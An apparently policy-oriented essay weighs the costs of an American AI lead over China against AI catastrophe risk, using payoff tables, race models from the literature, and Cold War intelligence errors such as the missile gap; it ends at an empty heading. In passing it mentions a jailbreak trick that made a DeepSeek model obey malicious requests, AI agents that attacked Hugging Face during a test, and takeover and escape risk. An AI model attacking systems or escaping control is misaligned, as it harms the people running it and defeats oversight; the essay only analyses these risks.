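Gwern's question applies to China too. If an American government would struggle to turn a year's lead into anything permanent, a Chinese one might as well. The threat of nuclear retaliation also deters ruthless governments, which weakens the reply an advocate might make, that Beijing would be more ruthless. China could still do harm without any grand plan, for example by spending the year finding unpatched holes in American software.

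### Worse than what?

The harm of a Chinese lead is how much worse the world would be with China ahead than with America ahead, so it excludes abuses that China would commit with AI in either case. China didn't need the world's best model for its cameras in Xinjiang, and a model that is seven months behind can still be used to read people's messages. A lead would therefore add less to repression inside China than a full list of abuses suggests. It would add more harm where being first matters, such as in finding software flaws.

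An American lead would have its own dangers. If it were big enough to dominate the world, it would give enormous power to a small group of officials and AI developers, and Mateusz warns that this might erode the democracy that Americans had raced to protect. Americans can still vote a government out, which is a good reason to prefer an American lead. But this advantage would be smaller if those officials and developers could stop voters and courts from restraining them.

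Max Tegmark, whom Mateusz quotes, calls the competition to build an AI that nobody can control a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose badly as soon as either finishes. Arbel and Tokson call racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "a race toward a brick wall".

An advocate can answer that if someone is going to build frontier AI anyway, it should be the more careful country. There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When an American government agency used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

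Those figures measure how well a model resists bad users, and are weaker evidence of whether its developers could control an agent that misbehaved on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. Because the Chinese Communist Party is determined to stay in power, it might even be quick to shut down an AI that threatened it, if officials dared to report the problem.

Still, if Chinese developers are more careless, a Chinese lead would make an AI catastrophe more likely. This is the best reason for someone who mainly fears AI to fear a Chinese lead as well. But an American lead doesn't stop a careless developer from building the same dangerous system seven months later. The lead helps only if America uses those months to prepare defences or to persuade China to be more careful.

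### Putting numbers on it

The fourth premise weighs the fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe (*q*) and its harm (*D*) against the rise in the chance of a Chinese lead (*p*) and its harm (*H*). Slowing down is worth it when

*q* × *D* > *p* × *H*.

This leaves out the ordinary harms of a delay, such as lost sales and medicines that arrive later. *q* also has to be a net figure. Astral Codex Ten points out that better AI might protect us from other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so a very long delay could increase those risks even as it reduced the risk from AI.

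Suppose an engineer and a general are discussing a six-month American pause. All their numbers are invented and use a scale on which an AI catastrophe does 100 units of harm.

| Invented input | Engineer | General |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe (*q*) | 4 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Harm of an AI catastrophe (*D*) | 100 | 100 |
| Rise in the chance of a Chinese lead (*p*) | 5 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
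| Harm of a Chinese lead (*H*) | 30 | 50 |
| Expected harm that the pause prevents (*q* × *D*) | 4 | 3 |
| Expected harm that the pause causes (*p* × *H*) | 1.5 | 20 |
| Answer | Pause | Don't pause |

The general and the engineer disagree about three of the four inputs, but only their disagreement about *p* determines whether they support the pause. If the general accepted the engineer's figures for both *q* and *H*, he would still expect the pause to cause three times as much harm as it prevented (12 against 4). If he accepted only her figure for *p*, he would support the pause, because he would expect it to prevent more harm than it caused (3 against 2.5). Likewise, she would oppose the pause if she accepted his figure for *p*, but not if she accepted his figures for *q* and *H*.

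So the engineer and the general can argue about whether a six-month pause would use up a seven-month lead, instead of about how bad the Chinese government is. The engineer might think Chinese developers would slow down because they had fewer American models to copy. The general might think those developers would carry on at full speed, and that the seven-month estimate could easily be two months too long. The general would change his mind if *p* fell below 6 points, and the engineer would change hers if it rose above about 13.

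For a two-week audit, *p* would be close to zero on either view, so the question would be whether the audit did any good. Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be as bad as an AI catastrophe could set *H* at 100, and then even the engineer's other figures would count against the pause, by 5 to 4. It therefore matters a lot whether a lead could be decisive. But the fast progress that would make it decisive would also make AI harder to control, so this person may have to raise *q* as well.

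Prasad and Welch allow an exception to their case for competing if concerns about existential safety become "overwhelming". Under the inequality, a smaller danger from AI is enough to justify a delay, as long as the delay would reduce that danger by more than it would add to the danger from China.

### A lead that nobody spends

The value of *q* also depends on what people do during the delay. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares several ways the world might handle the risk of an AI takeover. In the safest, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk of a takeover at 7%. (He calls this Plan A too, but it isn't the AI Futures Project's plan.) In the next safest, the American government secures one to three years. In a third, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on the problem.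 In the worst, hardly anyone makes an effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

He has also said that if Anthropic were three months ahead, the chance of a takeover would still be perhaps 20%, and he regards that as an optimistic case for the company. He thinks a lead of two or three years "spent well on safety" would lower the risk substantially, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

These are one researcher's guesses, and his plans differ in political support and effort as well as time, so we can't work out from them how much each extra month helps. But a lead helps only if it is used well. A company with a nine-month lead that used all of it to build a stronger model would be much closer to his worst plan than to the one in which the leader works on safety. A pause wouldn't help much either if safety research stopped too.

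Extra time also helps only if safety research progresses during it. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a model of Bostrom's in which long delays are worthwhile only when safety research advances at a moderate rate. In the model, waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

Anthropic is right that a close race would pressure companies to skip safety tests, and that a lead gives them time to be careful. But in its good scenario for 2028 the American lead is still growing, and the paper doesn't say that the laboratories use any of it to slow down. Amodei's September essay proposed using the lead that way. If America instead protects its lead by refusing every delay, its developers will reach the most dangerous models several months before China's do, but won't have used those months to learn how to control them.

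## What do formal models of races say about speed and safety?

The engineer and the general each wrote down a chance that a pause would put China ahead, without considering that China's plans depend partly on what its leaders expect America to do. American leaders are guessing about China in the same way. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, and researchers have used it to build small models of AI races in which a few imaginary players decide how fast to go and how careful to be. Researchers can use these models to work out what else has to be true before "they will race, so we must" follows, but not to predict what Beijing will do.

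### Two payoff tables

The simplest models come from Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an arms race in which racing costs one unit, and whoever races alone takes all ten units the other side owns. The table below shows the results with America and China as the players, with America's result first in each cell.

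| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| America races | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

Suppose that if China holds back, America gains 9 by racing and nothing by holding back. If China races, America loses 1 by racing and 10 by holding back. America then does better by racing, whatever it expects China to do. The same is true for China, so both race and lose 1, when both could have had 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The argument "They will race, so we must" doesn't fit this model, because America would race even if China didn't.

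Now suppose that if either side races, there is a 50% chance that the resulting AI destroys everything both sides own. If it doesn't, the game goes on as before.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| America races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If America races alone, it gives up one unit and has a 50% chance of losing its own ten units and a 50% chance of taking China's ten, for an average payoff of −1. So if China holds back, America should too. If China races, America should race, because its payoff is −6 if it races and −10 if it holds back. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, though either will leave to chase a hare if he thinks the other is about to. The argument "They will race, so we must" makes sense in this game, but it is good advice only if China really will race.

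With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, nobody should race. Few officials think the danger is near 45%. But in the tables, extinction is no worse than losing to China, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If extinction were ten times as bad, a loss of 100, the stag hunt would begin at about 8%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, so well-informed people could disagree about which table applies.

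An advocate of racing can fairly reply that, in the second table, America doesn't have to be sure that China will race, because racing is the better bet once the chance that China races exceeds 20%. But this threshold rises with the chance of disaster. If the chance of disaster is 60%, America should race only if China is more likely than not to do so, and at 70% it needs to be about 71% sure.

Even certainty that China will race might not justify America racing too. The second table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, and that losing to China is as bad as dying. Suppose instead that each racer brings its own 50% chance of disaster, so that two bring 75%, and that the loser of the race gives up five units instead of ten. If China races, America then loses 8.5 units on average by joining in and 7.5 by staying out. Under these assumptions, America should hold back whatever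 China does.

Grace made this case to a wider public in a May 2023 essay for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She argues that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person is tempted to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than someone else, although any sprint could drop them all in the water. She writes that whether to hurry depends on things like whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises when others speed up, which are the two numbers that changed in the last example.

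Her essay shows that AI might not be an arms race, which is a weaker claim than its title. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the first table applies and the race is real.

### How fear can start a race

Reassurance wouldn't help in the first table, because each country would race even if it completely trusted the other not to. It could prevent a race in the second, where each country races only if it fears that the other will. That fear can grow through a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both build up their capabilities.

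Suppose each government puts the chance that the other is racing at 10%, so both hold back. America then starts a crash programme, purely as a precaution. Chinese officials can see the programme but not the motive, so their estimate rises above 20% and they start a programme of their own. The Americans then conclude that their precaution was justified.

Matthew Rendall and his co-authors Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, but might feel it had to if the idea of a race took hold. This kind of mistake is easy to make with AI because nobody can count its capability the way an inspector counts missiles, and the tests for it are often wrong. If progress could suddenly speed up, a government might also fear that a rival who looked level today would be out of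 reach next year.

American words wouldn't be the only cause of such a race, since China has ambitions of its own.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

In both tables, a country either races or doesn't. Developers can also choose how careful to be, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which then works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. If the winner chose 0.6, there is a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of disaster.

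A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *hostility* towards the rival ("enmity" in the paper). A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with a hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know everything about each other. Let Δ be the gap between their capabilities, *e* their hostility and *s* the leader's safety. The follower can win only by being less careful than the leader. It draws level when its own safety is *s* − Δ, and wins with a shade less. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. So the follower stays behind as long as

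(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, capped at 1. This matches the paper's result.

Suppose the gap is 0.3.

| Hostility | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Suppose hostility is 0.5 until the leader's politicians start promising to dominate the world. The follower believes them, and its hostility rises to 0.75. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%, even though the gap hasn't changed. The leader can't stay at its old safety level of 0.6, because the follower could then win by dropping its own level to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, compared with only 0.15 for coming second.

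Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same hostility, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. If America leads, how careful it can be and still win therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much America fears a Chinese one. The White House's declaration that it is racing for "global dominance" may increase China's fear and so leave American developers less room for precautions, or it may change nothing if Beijing already assumed the worst.

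The gap between the leader and the follower is measured in units of safety rather than months. If full precautions would delay a developer by 14 months (an invented figure), a seven-month lead would be a gap of 0.5. With that lead, America could take full precautions when racing a follower with a hostility of 0.5, but only half of them when racing one with a hostility of 1.

Part of this result supports people who want America to race. Safety is zero when there is no gap between the competitors, however mild their hostility, so a lead is well worth having. But in the model, a lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses all of it to take precautions.

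Surprisingly, the risk of disaster in the model can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with a hostility of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind can tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win, which it couldn't judge without knowing either team's capability.

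The abstract generalizes this to say that the more teams know, the greater the danger. That is too strong, as the paper later concedes. With a hostility of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities.

Extra teams usually make the race less safe. With full information, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the whole range of capability if there are two teams, but a sixth if there are five.

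### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model has a number called *decisiveness*, which sets how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. Suppose two countries are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. If decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to only 52.5%, which is hardly worth the risk. The chance rises to 65% if decisiveness is 6, and to 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In an infinitely decisive race, the leader's safety is again the gap divided by hostility.

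Luck also changes the result about secrecy. Two countries that can see each other's progress may relax if they are far apart, or sprint if they are close. In an example with a hostility of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Whether the United States and China should tell each other about their progress therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI.

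Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 American planners could forecast how long the remaining work would take. If Amodei is right that AI's abilities grow predictably with computing power, AI may already be more like the bomb in 1942, and openness could be risky.

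They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In the version where nobody knows their own capability, two countries with a hostility of 0.9 would take 45% fewer precautions than if only the winner's counted, unless they had reason to take full precautions anyway.

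A larger lead isn't always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race with many rounds. In each round, a country can use its technology or wait until it understands the technology better, and a follower that waits may catch up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't take big risks unless it catches up.

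The danger falls when a capable and very hostile follower catches up with the leader. In the example of the two food vans, a second driver who is half an hour behind has no reason to hurry, and one who is level can win by driving normally. But a driver who is five minutes behind and desperate for the pitch takes the cliff road. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a wider gap never makes the leader less careful.

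Tighter chip controls, meant to lengthen the American lead, might put China so far behind that its developers give up on overtaking. They might instead leave China just far enough behind that its developers take more risks with safety to catch up, while also making China more hostile.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the total risk. To use invented percentages, suppose a country can choose between a weak version of a weapon with a 5% chance of disaster and a powerful version with a 40% chance, and it chooses the weak one. Researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 20%, and the country decides the gamble is worth it. The powerful version is now half as dangerous, but the risk everybody faces has risen from 5% to 20%. Once the technology is safe enough, further research does reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when the rivals are very hostile,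 because they need less encouragement to gamble.

### The case against racing, from the racers' own premises

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, starts from two assumptions behind a race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this.

If both are true, the race becomes more dangerous as winning becomes more valuable. A government that sees a rival about to succeed has a strong reason to attack first, so racing for an advantage in war could start one. Competition would also push developers to put speed before safety just as the technology was improving fastest, which would make them more likely to lose control of it.

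The trap exists only if both assumptions hold. An advocate can avoid it by claiming less, for example that a lead would help Chinese hackers or let China set technical standards. Nobody would start a nuclear war over either, but it would then be harder to argue that America should accept almost any danger to stay ahead.

The second assumption may not hold yet. Rendall and his co-authors point out that officials who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine America or China attacking a nuclear power to stop it from running data centres, which look harmless. Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. So the danger of war may be low now and rise as governments come to believe the racers' claims about superintelligence.

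Their own paper, published in October 2026, relies on a weaker premise. They think that AI as good as the best humans at most mental work may arrive within a few decades, that superintelligence could soon follow, and that some people believe the first country to build it could dominate the world. That belief could set off a race even if it is false. The race would then risk a rival overtaking America, a war, and humanity losing control of AI.

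The first danger is an odd reason not to race, because people who want to race are worried about the same thing. Staying out of a race doesn't make America more likely to win it. The first danger counts against racing only if the situation is a stag hunt and American racing would cause China to race. The danger of losing control doesn't depend on this, because an American AI could escape even if China did nothing.

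Rendall and his co-authors want America to work on controlling AI and share what it learns, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. America set a precedent in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

One of Grace's models shows how valuable sharing safety work could be. In it, a badly made AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. Your rival puts all its effort into speed, benefits from half of your safety work, and would use even a well-made AI slightly worse than you would. Racing too would give you an even chance of winning, but Grace finds that you should put everything into safety, even though you would then be sure to lose.

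By a rough calculation, if nobody works on safety, things go well about 86% of the time, whoever wins. If you give up the race to work on safety, and your work gives the rival a 50% chance of building a well-made AI, which it then uses badly 5% of the time, things go well about 90% of the time. But if the rival ignored your work, giving up the race would not have improved the odds. And if Stafford and colleagues are right, a rival that did use your work might take more risks.

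### What the models leave out

Nearly all these models treat a country as a single player, although several American companies are also racing each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing companies in one country. With three companies in the model, the most dangerous stretch of AI development lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If one rule set the same pace for all three in their joint interest, that stretch would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. A rule that could add only 12 months would lower the chance to 47%.

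Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose a strength of competition that would make the companies race at that speed, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The reasoning behind them is more useful. Each company gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the extra danger. That would be true however far behind China was, so a long American lead wouldn't by itself make American companies more careful. One company slowing down alone would also achieve much less than a rule that slowed them all.

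Gan makes the opposite omission and leaves out foreign rivals. In his model, if the companies published all their discoveries at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace. But he notes that foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

The models also mostly leave out domestic politics. The players in Grace's tables care about their whole country, but the people who decide may have other concerns. As she points out in Time, it may hardly matter to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to their investors. A president might worry more about being blamed for losing a lead this year than about a small rise in the chance of a disaster after he leaves office. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax will act as if the first table applied, even if the second does.

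None of these models allows for drafting either, so they may overstate how much ground a leader loses by slowing down.

In the full-information version of *Racing to the Precipice*, both teams also know the size of the gap between them. American officials don't know the size of the gap with China, and the model can show how misjudging it would change the outcome. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and hostility is 0.5, so the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. If the leader thinks the gap is only 0.15, it chooses 0.3 and wins, but the chance of disaster is 70% instead of 40%. If it thinks the gap is 0.45, it chooses 0.9. A follower who knows the true gap can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster is about 40%.

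The leader considers the two mistakes equally bad, because it assigns a value of 0.3 both to winning with a 30% chance of success and to the rival winning with a 60% chance. Anyone who doesn't mind which of them wins should be much more afraid of a leader who thinks the rival is closer than it is, because that mistake leads to the 30% chance.

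## What happened when earlier claims about a rival's lead were checked?

During the Second World War and the Cold War, American leaders several times mistakenly believed that a rival was close behind or already ahead, and built weapons in response. Historians can now compare those beliefs with what the rivals were doing.

### The German atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard believed he was racing Hitler (Belfield, 2022, *Are you really in a race?*).

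American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb programme's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall on America in 1943, a year before America would have any. He had seen no intelligence from Germany and assumed that the Germans knew whatever he knew. The programme moved from research to production at about this time, and in its most expensive year it cost 0.4% of America's GDP.

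According to Belfield, Hitler decided against a bomb programme in the same month. His experts thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, also couldn't rule out that the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere.

The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American programme, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't rely on this while he kept receiving reports that Germany had enough raw material. In November, eight months before the first American test, a team of scientists travelling with the Allied armies, the Alsos Mission, searched German papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government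 arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, who later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. Goudsmit was less sure at the time, and Groves was not convinced until the following spring.

By then the programme had other purposes. Officials had discussed Germany as the first target, and apparently rejected it, in May 1943, though the scientists whom Arjun Makhijani interviewed had known nothing about this. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, remembers Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left that December but told the story publicly only in 1985. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) cautions that his departure was more complicated than the usual account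 of a man acting on principle. But the work plainly continued after the original reason for it had gone.

The decision to start the bomb project was defensible. Belfield accepts that the scientists were "arguably right" given what they knew, and one reader of his essay argued that even a chance of a Nazi monopoly was reason enough. But the project's later history should worry people who expect America to slow down once it is safely ahead of China. America was safely ahead of Germany by late 1944, and Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left the project.

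### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach America from Soviet territory. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. The table draws on the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains a 1968 review by a CIA official; the account by two retired CIA analysts, Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*; and the State Department's declassified text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961).

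| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | The agencies jointly | Up to 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | The agencies jointly | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | The Air Force | About 200 missiles in mid-1961 |
| 1960 | The Army and Navy | About 50 missiles in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | The agencies jointly | 10–25 launchers at that time |
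| September 1961 | The Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |

Even 10–25 was somewhat high, and the CIA later reduced it. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear war analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, remembered the 1961 estimate as giving the Soviets "exactly four" missiles against about forty American ones. The September text is less precise. It lists one suspected operational base, at Plesetsk, which might have had as few as two launchers, or four or more. On any of these figures, the gap was in America's favour.

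By 1961 the supposed Soviet missile lead had influenced much US policy. After Sputnik the government started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy used the supposed lead against the Eisenhower administration in the 1960 election. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, says in an interview published by the National Security Archive that Kennedy was relying on a leaked Air Force report, and that he himself learned it was wrong after about three weeks in office. McNamara may only have suspected this at the time, since in February 1961 the CIA's estimators still described their evidence on deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal".

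The United States kept building missiles after the claim of a Soviet lead was corrected. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number that Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy said Congress would find "acceptably large", not one that McNamara could show to be necessary (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). By 1967 America also had 656 missiles on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967).

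The Soviets did eventually build a large force. A later estimate in the State Department's collection put it at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964. In another interview from the National Security Archive, McNamara says that the West had far more weapons than it needed, and that this "stimulated" the Soviets into a massive build-up. The West's surplus probably made the build-up bigger, but the estimate of September 1961 suggests that the Soviets had begun urgent work on a second, more practical ICBM in about 1958, before most of the American missiles existed. They seem to have skipped a clumsy first model and waited for a better one.

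The same estimate also confirmed earlier American intelligence that the Soviets had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Germans therefore had good reason to worry about Soviet missiles in 1960, a few years before Americans had good reason to.

### The nuclear-powered bomber

The American military began studying aircraft with nuclear engines in 1946. An early study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025), found that such an aircraft could fly but that newer technology would probably make it obsolete. The military still set up a full programme in 1951.

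On 1 December 1958 Aviation Week published "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber", which gave details of the thrust of the bomber's engines. According to Ingenium's *Fakes that pay off*, hundreds of newspapers repeated the story, and some reported that Air Force officers from the American programme had confirmed that the bomber existed. Three weeks later Aviation Week referred to "the Soviet feat of flying a nuclear powered bomber" as a fact.

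The Soviet nuclear-powered bomber did not exist. Aviation Week's retrospective, *1958*, calls the story an elaborate hoax that helped keep the American programme funded for a few more years. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion.

Nobody seems to know who started the hoax, and an honest mistake may have played a part. American intelligence had noticed a real prototype of an ordinary Soviet jet bomber, which it code-named Bounder. *Soviet Atomic Bombers* recounts that analysts wrote that they couldn't exclude a nuclear version. Ingenium also suggests that the magazine may have seen part of a briefing given the previous month by General Electric's nuclear aircraft department, which would have lost its work if the programme ended.

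America had already frightened the Soviets in much the same way. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force flew a bomber carrying a small reactor to test the shielding that would protect a crew from radiation. The reactor didn't power the plane. Soviet intelligence learned of one flight and took it for a step towards a nuclear-powered aircraft. The CIA's *Swallow and Caspian Sea* describes this effect on Soviet planners as the most significant result of the American work. The Soviets later flew a reactor in their own bomber, then gave up within a few years because ICBMs had made nuclear-powered bombers pointless.

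The magazine was wrong about what the Soviets had, but its readers could have asked, more usefully, what a nuclear-powered bomber would do that a missile couldn't. If the story had been true, the Soviet Union would have been first to own an aircraft that neither country wanted by the mid-1960s. The first premise of the argument about AI is that the capability gives a lasting advantage. The MIT study had cast doubt on that premise for the bomber before the race began.

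### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that America would give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. America destroyed its stocks and disbanded its programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed.

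In this case the Soviets made the mistaken claim about a rival. Belfield says Soviet leaders thought America was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat, and that this was at least part of why they cheated too. His evidence for what they thought is weak, because he relies mainly on two books about nuclear weapons. He also gives a less flattering explanation, which is that powerful officials and industries backed the Soviet programme and lobbied for it to grow.

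Whichever explanation is right, the history supports the claim that China wouldn't follow an American example. America stopped first, and publicly, but the Soviet Union expanded its own programme despite signing a treaty. Anyone who proposes an AI agreement that inspectors can't check should explain why it would work better than that treaty did.

It is much harder to say what the Soviet Union gained. It never used the weapons against America, which could have answered with nuclear ones. But they did endanger its own people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 of them. America gave up little by stopping, because having biological weapons doesn't protect a country from someone else's. The Soviet weapons might have proved more useful in a war than this suggests, but no such war happened.

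Nixon's decision is therefore a reasonable precedent for restraint on an AI model that helps people make pathogens, but a poor one for a model that finds software flaws, because being first does offer protection there.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

America has also underestimated its rivals. After 1945, one American estimate was that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one after four years, on 29 August 1949. Belfield credits spies inside the American programme, which would make this a case of drafting.

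Germany made a similar mistake in 1942. Its experts thought it extremely unlikely that America or anyone else would build an atomic bomb during the war, which was one reason they felt safe giving up on building one themselves.

American analysts may have become too cautious after the missile gap. In the mid-1960s, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 514–582 ICBM launchers by the 1968 financial year. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700. Both figures are forecasts, so comparing them doesn't show which was right, but McNamara thought his analysts' numbers were too low even though he had recognised that the missile gap didn't exist.

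### Why the mistakes lasted

Secrecy on both sides made each claim hard to check. Foreigners could barely travel in the Soviet Union. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that ICBMs were in mass production, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. On the American side, according to Ellsberg, officials threatened Rotblat with deportation if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, and the 1961 figures that ended the missile gap claim were classified above top secret.

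Analysts also had difficulty proving that the Soviet Union didn't have more missile sites. In April 1960 a small group of officers from the armed services and intelligence agencies reported that the only working Soviet ICBM site was the test range at Tyuratam. They were roughly right, and they briefed the head of the CIA. But much of the country hadn't been photographed, and the estimators had concluded that they couldn't rule out missiles just because they had no evidence of them. They changed the estimate only after satellites had photographed much more of the country. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes.

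The Air Force's dissent in September 1961 shows that people can keep an expectation even after it has been checked. One of its four reasons for believing the Soviet Union had more missiles was that the country's aggressive foreign policy suggested a large force. Ellsberg, by contrast, had assumed that the Soviets wanted to conquer the world, and began to doubt it when he learned how few missiles they had built.

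The Air Force also stood to gain from a high estimate, since it would operate the missiles that America built in response. McNamara insisted that its officers weren't lying. The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, because money for Air Force missiles might come out of their budgets. Their estimate was the lowest, but still at least twice the real figure. Ignoring every estimate from an interested party would have excluded the most accurate one.

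The fear of underestimating a rival probably mattered even more. McNamara said in 1967 that "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." If being unprepared for a real threat would do 20 times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance that the threat is real is above about 5%. Someone who follows this rule will often prepare for threats that turn out not to exist, though each decision to prepare may still have been right.

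This defends many of the people in these cases, but only if preparing is fairly harmless. If preparing means building something dangerous sooner, or scaring the rival into building it too, the ratio might be only two to one, and the threat would have to be more than 33% likely to justify preparing. The rule is also for choosing what a government should do, and officials still need an accurate estimate of the threat. If they plan for 500 missiles to be safe, they still need to be told that the most likely number is 20.

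### What carries over to AI

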